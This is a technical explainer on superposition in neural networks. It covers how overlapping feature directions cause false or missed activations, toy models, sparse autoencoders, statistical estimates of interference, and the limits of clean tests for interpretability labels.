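# How Superposition Can Make a Model's Features Activate on Unexpected Inputs, and How Far This Can Be Bounded

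## How features that share dimensions interfere

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into a long list of numbers at each layer, called activations. Much of the research into what these numbers represent, known as interpretability, assumes that a layer represents many separate properties of the input, called features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Networks appear to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, which is possible only if some of the directions overlap. This is called superposition. Because of the overlap, an active feature shifts the measured values of others. These shifts are usually small, but for some combinations of features they add up to a large one, and another feature then seems to be active on an unrelated input.

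Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a language model that tracks Hebrew text, and has checked the label on thousands of passages. Hebrew text scores about 1 along this direction, and the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as Hebrew. The model is then given an English web page that contains no Hebrew but mixes chess notation, guitar chords, a legal citation, an HTTP header, a cake recipe and a price in yen. Each of these six properties has its own direction, which overlaps slightly with the Hebrew direction and adds 0.1 to the score. Together they add 0.6, so the page counts as Hebrew. Pages with only one or two of the properties score 0.1 or 0.2, so the researcher's earlier checks didn't reveal the problem.

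The failure is hypothetical, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found and studied a feature for Hebrew script in a small language model, as described in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Features, directions and overlap

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude any properties a network uses that nobody has understood yet. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. To study interference, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, here as a direction.

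When a feature is present, the network multiplies a vector, called the feature direction, by the feature's strength and adds the result to its activations. A readout is any procedure that estimates this strength from the activations. The simplest readout is a linear probe, which takes the inner product of the activations with a fixed readout direction. The Hebrew detector above is a linear probe with a threshold.

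Single neurons often make poor readouts because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, though they can also arise without it. A readout that looks specific on the inputs used to label it may also respond to unrelated content in other inputs, which is called hidden polysemanticity.

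Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, count overlapping directions as superposition only if some decoder can recover the feature values to a stated accuracy. That accuracy is averaged over a distribution of inputs, so a set of features can meet the condition even if the decoder fails badly on particular inputs.

### The readout formula

Write d for the number of dimensions in the layer, N for the number of features it stores and k for the number active on one input. Let x₁, …, x_N be the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and w₁, …, w_N their directions. The activation vector is then

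h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N + ξ

where ξ stands for everything in the activations that the list of features leaves out. To read feature i, take the inner product of both sides with its readout direction rᵢ:

rᵢ·h = (rᵢ·wᵢ) xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + rᵢ·ξ

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the three parts signal, cross-talk and residual.

The signal is the feature's own strength, with the readout direction normally scaled so that rᵢ·wᵢ is 1. The middle sum is the interference. Each factor rᵢ·wⱼ is an overlap, the inner product of one feature's readout direction with another feature's direction. The largest absolute overlap between any two different features in a set is the set's coherence. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the sum has at most k nonzero terms on a given input, however many features the layer stores. On the English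 web page, the signal is 0 and the interference is the sum of six terms of 0.1.

The sign of an overlap determines which error it can cause. Positive overlaps push the readout up and can produce a false activation, which is a readout above threshold when the feature is absent. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also links a more positive inner product to a higher chance of spurious activation. Negative overlaps pull the readout down. If the six features had overlaps of −0.1 and the page contained Hebrew at strength 1, the readout would be 0.4, which is a missed activation.

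The residual depends on how complete the researcher's list of features is. If nobody has identified the chess-notation feature, its contribution of 0.1 is part of rᵢ·ξ, which an interference estimate covering only known features omits.

The readout direction can differ from the feature direction, so a researcher can reduce some overlaps by choosing a better probe, without changing the network. But when the number of features N exceeds the number of dimensions d, no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference. Removing it all would require the N × N table of readout values to have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. That would give the table rank N, which is impossible because its rank is at most d.

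### Why sharing pays when features are rare

Suppose a layer has one dimension and two features to represent. Each feature is independently on at strength 1 with probability p, and otherwise off. If the layer stores the first feature exactly and drops the second, the expected squared error is p, because the dropped feature is wrong whenever it is on. Alternatively, the two features can point in opposite directions, +1 and −1, with positive activations read as the first feature and negative ones as the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both read as absent. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error as 2p², which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

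The gain depends on sparsity (each feature is rarely active) and on a nonlinear readout. The best linear readout of the same arrangement explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rarely the features are active.

Sharing dimensions causes even less interference in high-dimensional spaces. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for a fixed tolerance the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Features that rarely occur together can also share dimensions with little interference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics, since few texts strongly involve both. Features in language models do seem to share dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that actual models show strong superposition, and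 that among models of equal width, those with more superposition have lower loss.

### The toy model: what ReLU and bias remove

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of N artificial feature strengths. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into d dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again. The output is

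x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b holds one adjustable constant, a bias, for each feature. Training adjusts W and b so that x′ matches x, with squared errors weighted by each feature's importance. The columns of W are the feature directions, and WᵀW is the table of their overlaps. This is the readout formula again, with rᵢ = wᵢ, no residual, and a bias and a ReLU applied to the result.

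How many of five features the network stores in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

This happens because, as S approaches 1, the training loss comes mostly from inputs with no active features or only one. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, it causes an error of ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)² in feature j. This error is zero if the overlap wⱼ·wᵢ is negative, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss on these inputs. Interference accumulates on inputs with several active features, but those inputs have little effect on training.

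Suppose a model represents three features as unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with zero bias. The dot product of any two directions is then −½. If one feature is active at strength t, the three readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength. If two features are active at strength t, the output is t/2 for each of them and zero for the third, so the model identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength t, each readout is t − t/2 − t/2 = 0, so none of them is recovered.

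A better decoder can't fix this last case, because the three vectors sum to zero and the activations are identical to those of an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that the error grows without limit as t grows. The same cancellation happens when the strengths are unequal. For example, strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give the same activations as 1, 0 and 0. Elhage and colleagues consider the combination with all features active the best one to leave unrepresented when the features are equally important and equally sparse.

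The triangle produces missed activations but no false ones, because all its overlaps are negative. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions with no positive overlap between any two, so among five directions in a plane, at least one pair must overlap positively. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs overlap by −0.81. A single feature active at strength 1 therefore gives each neighbour a readout of 0.31, which the ReLU lets through.

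A negative bias can remove this interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained pentagons had a slight negative bias, with longer feature directions to compensate. But a negative bias also suppresses weak signals, because it can't distinguish them from weak interference. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the bias exactly cancels the interference that a lone feature at strength 1 causes in its neighbours, while that feature's own output stays at 1. The bias is then −0.45, and a lone feature at strength x has an output of 1.45x − 0.45. At strength 0.5 the output is 0.28, and below strength 0.31 it is zero.

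When the two neighbours of a third feature are both active at strength 1 and the third is off, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along the third direction, at 0.62 of its length. The readout is then 0.45 for the absent feature and zero for the two present ones, although either neighbour alone would leave the third at exactly zero. This is a small version of the Hebrew case. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, the rate that Elhage and colleagues used for their pentagon, these two occur without the other three on about one input in 470. The false activation appears only when their strengths sum to more than 1, which halves that rate.

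### When features occur together

The toy model above draws its features independently, but features in text tend to occur together, which changes the effect of interference. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. They found that the directions reflected which words tend to appear together, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". In the clearest case, the network can barely reconstruct "Beatles" when the word is presented alone, but the surrounding words improve its reconstruction in 81% of the held-out samples that contain it. When similar surrounding words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias keep its readout low.

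*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds evidence of meaningful overlap in language models too. In the relatively small set of features it checks against human ratings, overlaps encode relations between concepts, so interference is not always noise. A readout that takes part of its signal from concepts that usually appear with the target concept is more accurate on familiar text. But it depends on the correlations in the training data, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the interference lines up less well with the signal when those correlations change. A feature's label may then be less reliable.

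### Sparse autoencoders

Feature directions are known in a toy model but have to be estimated in a trained network, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, or latent, by taking an inner product with the activations, adding a bias and setting low values to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's direction and sums the results. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activations and this sum, plus a penalty on the activity of the latents, which pushes the SAE to use few at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. More recent designs often change the cut-off. *Discovering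 Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. This avoids the shrinkage that a bias causes in strong signals.

Every latent is a readout, so the readout formula applies to it whether or not it matches a feature of the model. Its encoder weights are the readout direction, and its false activations come from the overlaps between those weights and the model's feature directions. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct belongs to the residual. SAEs also suggest how far language models are from the toy model's limit of one active feature. For example, He and colleagues trained SAEs to average 80 or 160 active latents per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the number of active features is similar, nearly every input involves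 many interference terms at once.

### Average, tail and worst case

The size of the interference can be measured in three ways, and the results differ for the two features that share one dimension. Suppose each feature is on 1% of the time. The average error is then small, with the readout explaining 99% of each feature's variance. Training losses and reconstruction scores measure this kind of average.

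In this example, the readout goes badly wrong when both features are on. If the features occur independently, this happens on one in 10,000 inputs. If they tend to occur together, it happens more often, up to one in 100 inputs.

The worst case is the largest error possible on any permitted input, however improbable. In this example, it occurs when both features are present at full strength and both read as absent. Making the features rarer lowers the average error and makes large errors less common, but it does not change the worst case, which anyone who can choose the input can produce.

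## Calculating how much interference to expect

With two features in one dimension, it is possible to list every case and see which ones go wrong. A layer that stores a million features has far too many combinations for that. But four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how often interference pushes an absent feature over a threshold: the width d, the number of stored features N, the number k active on one input, and the threshold t above which a readout counts as active. The calculation has three steps:

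1. Estimate the typical size of one overlap. For random feature directions, this is 1/√d.
2. Combine the contributions of the k active features into a standard deviation σ for the interference. If each has strength 1, σ = √(k/d).
3. Find the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than t/σ standard deviations, and multiply it by N − k, the number of absent features.

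The calculation gives the expected number of false activations per input. Because this is an expectation, it holds even if false activations tend to occur together on the same inputs. The calculation assumes that feature directions have length 1 and, initially, that the readout takes the inner product with the feature's own direction.

### How small the overlaps can be

The first step would be too pessimistic if training could find an arrangement with much smaller overlaps than random directions have. There is a limit to what it can gain. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with N larger than d, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs satisfy

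Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ N(N − d)/d

Shi and colleagues give a short proof using the N × N table of inner products between all the directions, which has 1s on its diagonal. The table's eigenvalues sum to N, because the diagonal does, and at most d of them are nonzero, because the table has rank at most d. If d numbers sum to N, their squares total at least N²/d, with the minimum reached when all the numbers equal N/d. The squared entries of a symmetric table have the same total as its squared eigenvalues, so they also total at least N²/d. The diagonal contributes N to this total, so the squared off-diagonal entries total at least N²/d − N, which equals N(N − d)/d.

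There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the mean, which gives the Welch bound on the coherence:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

The triangle, whose three directions are 120 degrees apart, meets both bounds because every overlap has size ½. The regular pentagon meets only the first. Its squared overlaps sum to 7.5, the minimum for five directions in a plane, but its largest overlap has size 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61.

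Random directions come very close to the minimum mean squared overlap. If we choose coordinates so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the mean overlap is zero. With d = 4,096 and N = 1,000,000, the typical overlap is 1/√4,096, or 0.0156, and the best possible arrangement lowers the mean squared overlap by only 0.4%.

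A better linear readout doesn't get around this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves the same minimum for any set of linear readouts that each return their own feature at full strength. Shi and colleagues show that, without the full-strength condition, a linear readout can cut the squared error by a factor of N/d, which is 244 here, if the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance, and have directions that attain the minimum. However, this readout returns each feature at only 1/244 of its strength. The interference shrinks by the same factor, so a detector with a threshold gains nothing.

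### A worked example

Suppose d = 4,096, N = 1,000,000 and k = 100, with every active feature at strength 1. Each active feature adds a number with mean zero and mean square 1/4,096 to the readout of an absent feature. If these numbers are independent, their mean squares add up, so the interference has variance 100/4,096 and standard deviation σ = 10/64, or about 0.156. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) models the interference in toy networks the same way, with an extra factor for the mean squared strength of the active features.

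A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.00069, so about 690 of the 999,900 absent features activate on each input, almost seven times the 100 features that are present. A threshold of 0.8 is 5.12 standard deviations above zero, and the probability of exceeding it is 1.5 in 10 million. The expected number of false activations is then 0.15 per input, or about one every six or seven inputs.

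To judge a single label, we need the false activation rate for one feature. If all the features are equally common, each is present on one input in 10,000. At a threshold of 0.5, a given feature activates falsely on about 7 inputs in 10,000, so only about one in eight of its activations is correct. At 0.8, it activates falsely on one input in 6.5 million, so almost all of its activations are correct, provided that every input contains roughly 100 features at strength 1.

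### Inputs with unusually many active features

Suppose an input has 400 active features. The standard deviation doubles to 0.3125, so the threshold of 0.8 is only 2.56 standard deviations above zero, and about 5,200 absent features exceed it. Quadrupling k has multiplied the number of false activations by about 34,000, because the threshold is half as many standard deviations from zero and the normal distribution falls off steeply. A given absent feature activates falsely on one in 190 such inputs.

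Many small contributions can together activate a feature unexpectedly, even when no pair of features has an unusually large overlap. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and the largest overlap among them is typically only about 0.11. A single feature active at strength 1 therefore could not bring another near the threshold, and checking each pair separately would miss this danger.

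Using the average value of k can also greatly underestimate the number of false activations. If 99% of inputs have 100 active features and 1% have 400, the mean is 103, for which the calculation predicts 0.23 false activations per input. The actual average is about 52, and nearly all of them occur on the inputs with 400 active features. Smaller variations in k also matter. If the features occur independently, k has a standard deviation of about 10 across inputs, which is enough to raise the average number of false activations at a threshold of 0.8 from 0.15 to about 0.3. Features in text tend to occur together, so k may well vary more. It makes sense to run the calculation both for typical inputs and for those with the most active features that the model is likely to receive.

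Researchers can't measure k directly in a language model, but they can easily measure the length of the activation vector. By the symmetry argument above, the inner product of an activation vector h with a random direction has a mean square of |h|²/d, whatever h consists of. If h is the sum of k nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, |h|² is about k, so this result matches the earlier formula. Researchers can therefore replace k with |h|², with length measured in units of the feature's typical strength. This includes the contribution of features nobody has identified. It is best to subtract the average activation vector first, because a component that is the same on every input shifts each readout by a fixed amount.

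### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold gives fewer false activations but more missed ones. A feature present at strength x has a readout of x plus interference, so the readout misses it whenever the interference is below t − x. Under the same assumptions as before, the trade-off is as follows:

| Threshold | False activations per input, k = 100 | False activations per input, k = 400 | Features at strength 1 missed, k = 100 | Features at strength 0.5 missed, k = 100 |
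|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 55,000 | 0.07% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 62 | 27,000 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 13,000 | 2.7% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 5,200 | 10% | 97% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the readout misses one in ten features active at full strength and almost all features active at half strength. This matters if a feature is a warning sign that a monitor should catch while it is still weak.

No fixed threshold suits both kinds of input. Reducing the false activations at k = 400 to 0.15 per input would require a threshold of 1.6, but the readout would then miss 97% of the features present at strength 1. A threshold that rises with the length of the activation vector would keep the false activations steady, but it would miss more features when many are active.

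In the toy model, the negative bias works as a threshold, which training sets to reduce the squared error. Guo and colleagues calculate the bias that minimises this error. As features become very sparse, it approaches √(2 log(N/k)) standard deviations of the interference, which is 4.3 for the running example. The equation behind this limit gives a lower answer at realistic sizes. For N/k = 10,000 and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, it gives about 3.4 standard deviations. At that level, about 340 absent features still have an output above zero on each input. Training leaves them in place because most of these outputs are small and add little to the squared error, while a higher threshold would weaken real signals. Someone who treats any nonzero output as a sign that the feature is present would wrongly count all 340.

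### Do trained models resemble random directions?

The estimate so far assumes random directions rather than trained ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests this assumption on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. It examines the output head, a matrix with one row per token. Each row's inner product with the final activations determines the probability that the model assigns to that token coming next, so the rows work as readout directions for tokens. The paper scales every row to length 1 and computes the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap roughly follows 1/d across the four families, as it would for random directions.

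This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The authors describe the data as quite noisy and don't fit a line to them. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, and the output head is at the end of the model, while most interpretability work is on the middle layers.

Borobia and colleagues analysed 40 matrices of directions from released models, 24 from the decoders of sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of a language model. For each matrix, they calculated how much interference remains with the best possible linear readout and divided it by the theoretical minimum. Random directions gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, while all 40 trained matrices gave higher ratios, between 1.0055 and 1.2018. When the autoencoders came from a model with random weights, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065, so the excess seems to reflect what the model has learned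 and not the way autoencoders are trained. However, that comparison used only one pair of models.

In the running example, a 20% excess in the mean squared overlap raises σ from 0.156 to 0.171, which increases the false activations at a threshold of 0.8 from 0.15 to 1.5 per input. The highest ratio came from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, while the last layer of the same model had a ratio of 1.02, which would give 0.19 false activations per input. So the estimated number of false activations can be off by a factor of ten or so, even with a good measurement of the average overlap, if that measurement comes from a different layer.

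The excess also varies between features. Borobia and colleagues measure this with leverage, hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, where W is the matrix with the feature directions as columns. The leverages of all the features sum to d, so hᵢ can be read as feature i's share of the d dimensions. With the best linear readout, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others sum to 1/hᵢ − 1. A feature with half the average leverage therefore has about twice the interference variance. In the running example, its false activation rate at a threshold of 0.8 is one in 6,800 inputs, compared with one in 6.5 million for an average feature. Anyone with a complete list of feature directions can calculate the leverage of the feature whose label they want to trust. If they use an autoencoder's decoder in place of the true directions, the accuracy of the result depends on how well the decoder matches them.

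Rare features probably get less than an equal share of the dimensions. Guo and colleagues found that more frequent features in their toy networks occupy more dimensions and receive less interference. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, frequent features have mean squared overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, while those of rare features exceed 1/d and in some cases hardly shrink as the network gets wider. If language models behave similarly, the standard estimate understates interference for labels of rare concepts.

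All of these measurements concern the average squared overlap, but two sets of directions with the same average can produce very different numbers of false activations. Borobia and colleagues give the extreme example of a set made of many copies of the same perpendicular directions. With 244 copies of 4,096 directions, there are about a million features, and their mean squared overlap is exactly the theoretical minimum. But each feature has an overlap of 1 with its 243 duplicates and 0 with every other feature. When 100 features are active at strength 1, about 24,000 inactive features also appear to be active at full strength. Random directions would produce an average of 0.15 false activations at a threshold of 0.8.

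No useful network would store its features like that, though milder grouping does occur. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that in toy models at full capacity, features separate into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its group. The interference on a grouped feature therefore depends much more on how many features in its own group are active than on k.

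The average squared overlap can also hide a small bias in the overlaps. Suppose the mean overlap is 0.001 instead of zero. This changes the mean squared overlap by 0.4%, far too little to notice in noisy data. But the contributions of the active features now tend to add up, so the average interference grows in proportion to k, while the standard deviation grows only with √k. At k = 100, the bias adds 0.1 to every readout and raises the number of false activations at a threshold of 0.8 from 0.15 to 3.7. At k = 400, it adds 0.4 and raises the number from 5,200 to about 100,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* gives some reason to expect such a bias in the output head. "Cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training draws the directions of such tokens together. Guo and colleagues found a mean overlap very close to zero, but their toy features occur independently.

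The estimate could also be too high. Guo and colleagues note that the normal distribution overestimates the tail of the interference in their trained networks. Training has arranged the directions in those networks so that large interference is rare, at least for the combinations of features that occurred during training. The random-direction estimate is best treated as a baseline, since the interference for a particular feature in a particular layer can be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

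### The numbers nobody knows well

The only quantity in the calculation that is certain is d. Researchers don't agree on what a feature is, so they have no agreed way to count N or k in a language model, or to determine how the strengths are spread. These three unknowns affect the estimated interference by very different amounts.

N matters least. The expected number of false activations is nearly proportional to N, so ten million features would give 1.5 per input at a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.15, but the false activation rate of any one feature barely changes. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary is a poor guide to N, because researchers choose it. N counts only the features that the layer stores, which can be fewer than the data contains. Guo and colleagues found that narrow toy networks leave some features out, and that the width needed to store them all grows roughly as k log(N/k).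 For the running example that is about 920 dimensions, so a width of 4,096 would be ample. Guo and colleagues suggest that their results might make it possible to measure the number of features in language indirectly, but they leave this for future work.

The estimate is far more sensitive to k. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.8, a k of 80 would give 0.005 false activations per input, and a k of 160 would give 26. These are the lower and higher averages for the autoencoders of He and colleagues, so two reasonable settings for the same kind of autoencoder give estimates that differ by a factor of about 5,000. Neither average is a measurement of k. An autoencoder that uses few latents leaves weak features out of its reconstruction, but those features still interfere.

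For a given mean strength, a wider spread of strengths increases interference, as a larger k does, because the variance of the interference is k/d times the mean squared strength. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Their mean is still 1, but their mean square is 4/3, which raises the number of false activations per input at a threshold of 0.8 from 0.15 to 4.6. If the standard deviation of the strengths equals their mean, the variance of the interference doubles, as if k were 200, and there are about 150 false activations per input. One feature at strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features at strength 1, so an input with an ordinary number of active features may still have high interference.

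## Why a feature can look clean on the inputs people test

The same amount of interference can be easy or very hard to notice in a test, depending on how many features combine to produce it. Suppose the Hebrew detector has an overlap of 0.6 with Arabic text. Every Arabic passage then scores 0.6 and counts as Hebrew. If one passage in 10,000 is Arabic, a test on a million passages includes about 100 such mistakes, and anyone who reads the passages that activate the detector will notice them. The six properties on the English web page also add up to 0.6, but only when all six are present. A test can include thousands of passages with chess notation and thousands with guitar chords without any false activations.

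### One large overlap or many small ones

Training also removes one large overlap more readily than several small ones with the same total. In the toy model, the loss is the squared error of each readout. An overlap of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the loss every time the Arabic feature is active. An overlap of 0.1 adds only 0.01 when its feature is active, so six of them add 0.06 in total if the six features are as common as Arabic. A bias of −0.1 reduces even that to zero, except on inputs that contain at least two of the six features.

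*Toy Models of Superposition* linked this kind of interference to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit the way small overlaps add up, and that they are limited only by how much they may change the input.

There is some direct evidence that training limits how much any two feature directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained toy networks to convergence on features that were each active on one input in a thousand. The feature directions formed no clean geometric pattern, but their overlaps had an upper limit.

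The cap may fail for rare features, because training can only correct an overlap on inputs where one of the features is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from a toy network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. With each feature active on 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. A rare concept in a language model could keep a large overlap for the same reason, although the toy result can't be used to predict how long the correction would take. Researchers could still find that overlap easily if they thought to test inputs that contain the other feature.

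### What a clean test can rule out

If two features are each active on one input in 10,000 and occur independently, they are active together on one input in 100 million. A test on a million inputs has about a 1% chance of including such an input, and a 95% chance would take about 300 million inputs. For three such features, the chance that a million inputs include one where all three are active is about one in a million, and for six features it is about 10⁻¹⁸.

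Features in text don't occur independently. Two closely related features may appear together in nearly every input that contains either, while features from very different kinds of text may never appear together.

A test can reveal a problem by including any combination of features that pushes the readout over the threshold, though, and a layer with a million features has an enormous number of such combinations. In the running example, with 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, a given feature activates falsely on about 7 inputs in 10,000. A test of a million inputs would include about 700 false activations, which a careful tester would notice. At a threshold of 0.8, the expected number is 0.15, and about 86% of million-input tests would find none.

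If a feature activates falsely on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs show no false activation is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so if a test on n inputs finds no false activation, the 95% upper limit on q is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had during a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A count of zero does not show that the event never happens, as *Missing data as data* points out about crime reports.

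For a rare feature, the limit is useful only when n is large. Suppose a concept is present on one input in 10,000. A clean test on 10,000 inputs gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, so the feature could still have three false activations for every correct one. A clean test on a million inputs lowers this ratio to at most three false activations for every 100 correct ones.

The inputs must also be independent. If a false activation depends on what a document is about, then for a million tokens from 1,000 documents, n is closer to 1,000 than to a million, and the limit is closer to 3 in 1,000. If a researcher tests many features, some features with false activations will also pass by luck. Out of 1,000 features that each have a false activation rate of exactly 3/n, about 50 would show no false activation in n inputs.

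The most serious restriction is that the limit applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled. Suppose that 100 of the million test inputs have 400 active features and the rest have 100. At a threshold of 0.8, the test has about an even chance of finding no false activations, which would put the limit at 3 in a million. But if someone uses the detector only on documents with 400 active features, it activates falsely on one in 190 of them, which is more than 1,700 times the limit.

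The rule of three also works for subgroups, and drug-safety researchers apply it to age groups. Here it would have given a warning, because a clean result on only 100 inputs with 400 active features each gives a limit of 3 in 100 for such inputs, which is consistent with the actual rate of one in 190. A separate limit is therefore worth reporting for each kind of input that matters. The rule gives no limit for combinations that the test data doesn't contain, because n is zero.

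### How co-occurrence shapes the overlaps

Training sets the overlaps between features according to which features appear together. Suppose two features are each active, at strength 1, on one input in 10,000, and the readout has a ReLU and no bias. If their overlap is +c, each causes an error of c in the other's readout whenever it is active alone. If their overlap is −c, the ReLU removes that error, and the only error occurs when both are active, which lowers each readout by c. For independent features, the positive overlap therefore produces about 10,000 times as much average error as the negative one. If the two features never appear together, the negative overlap produces no error. Training therefore penalizes positive overlaps between such features but not negative ones.

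In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always active together tended to get perpendicular directions when there was room, while features that could not be active together tended to interfere, usually with negative overlaps. In a larger network with two sets of features that were active together, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the network as a whole stored more features than it had dimensions. If language models do the same, a researcher who tests a feature only on legal text, or only on code, would see very little interference, because the large overlaps would be between features from different kinds of text.

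Olah and colleagues examined these overlaps directly. They set up two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two randomly chosen features from the same set, never one from each, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each set is used half the time, a given pair from the same set is active together on about one input in 9,900, which is often enough to affect training. After training, the overlaps between sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

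This evidence is thin. Olah and colleagues call the whole note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of results at a lab meeting. But the result agrees with the earlier toy networks and the cost calculation, and its consequence follows from the readout formula.

Consider the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics again, two subjects that few texts combine. Suppose that their features have an overlap of −0.7 and that a third feature, for sailing, has an overlap of 0.35 with each of them. All three directions have length 1, and such an arrangement is geometrically possible. The readouts are then:

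| Input | Eiffel Tower readout | Quantum physics readout | Sailing readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower only | 1 | −0.7 | 0.35 |
| Quantum physics only | −0.7 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every readout is correct when only one of the two subjects is present. But for a news story about a quantum physics lecture at the Eiffel Tower, all three readouts are wrong. The detector misses both subjects and reports sailing, which the story doesn't mention.

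Missed activations like these are harder to catch than false ones. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a missed activation is never among them. To find one, a researcher needs inputs that contain the concept and were chosen without using the readout. Only those inputs count towards n in the rule of three. If a concept is present on one input in 10,000, a million inputs will include only about 100 that contain it. Even if the readout detects all 100, it could still miss about 3% of cases, and most of the 100 will show the concept alongside the other concepts it usually appears with.

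When features rarely occur together, tests miss the combination and training does little to reduce the overlaps between them. If the test data resembles the training data, as it usually does, large negative overlaps are therefore most likely in the untested combinations. The previous section's estimate from random directions does not allow for this because it treats every pair of features alike, so it could be roughly right for ordinary text but far too low for text that mixes subjects in a new way.

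New combinations of features can arise when people use a model for something its developers didn't anticipate, or when someone creates them deliberately. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

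### When features rely on their usual company

Features that often appear together can have the opposite problem, because their readouts may come to depend on one another. This happens in the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, whose analysis of a simpler linear network shows how the dependence arises.

Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that their values on all training inputs lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the layer. A linear network can then reconstruct these inputs exactly, even though it has more features than dimensions. Feature i, with direction wᵢ, contributes |wᵢ|² times its own strength to its readout. If wᵢ is shorter than 1, this is less than the feature's full strength, and interference from the other features supplies the remaining fraction, 1 − |wᵢ|².

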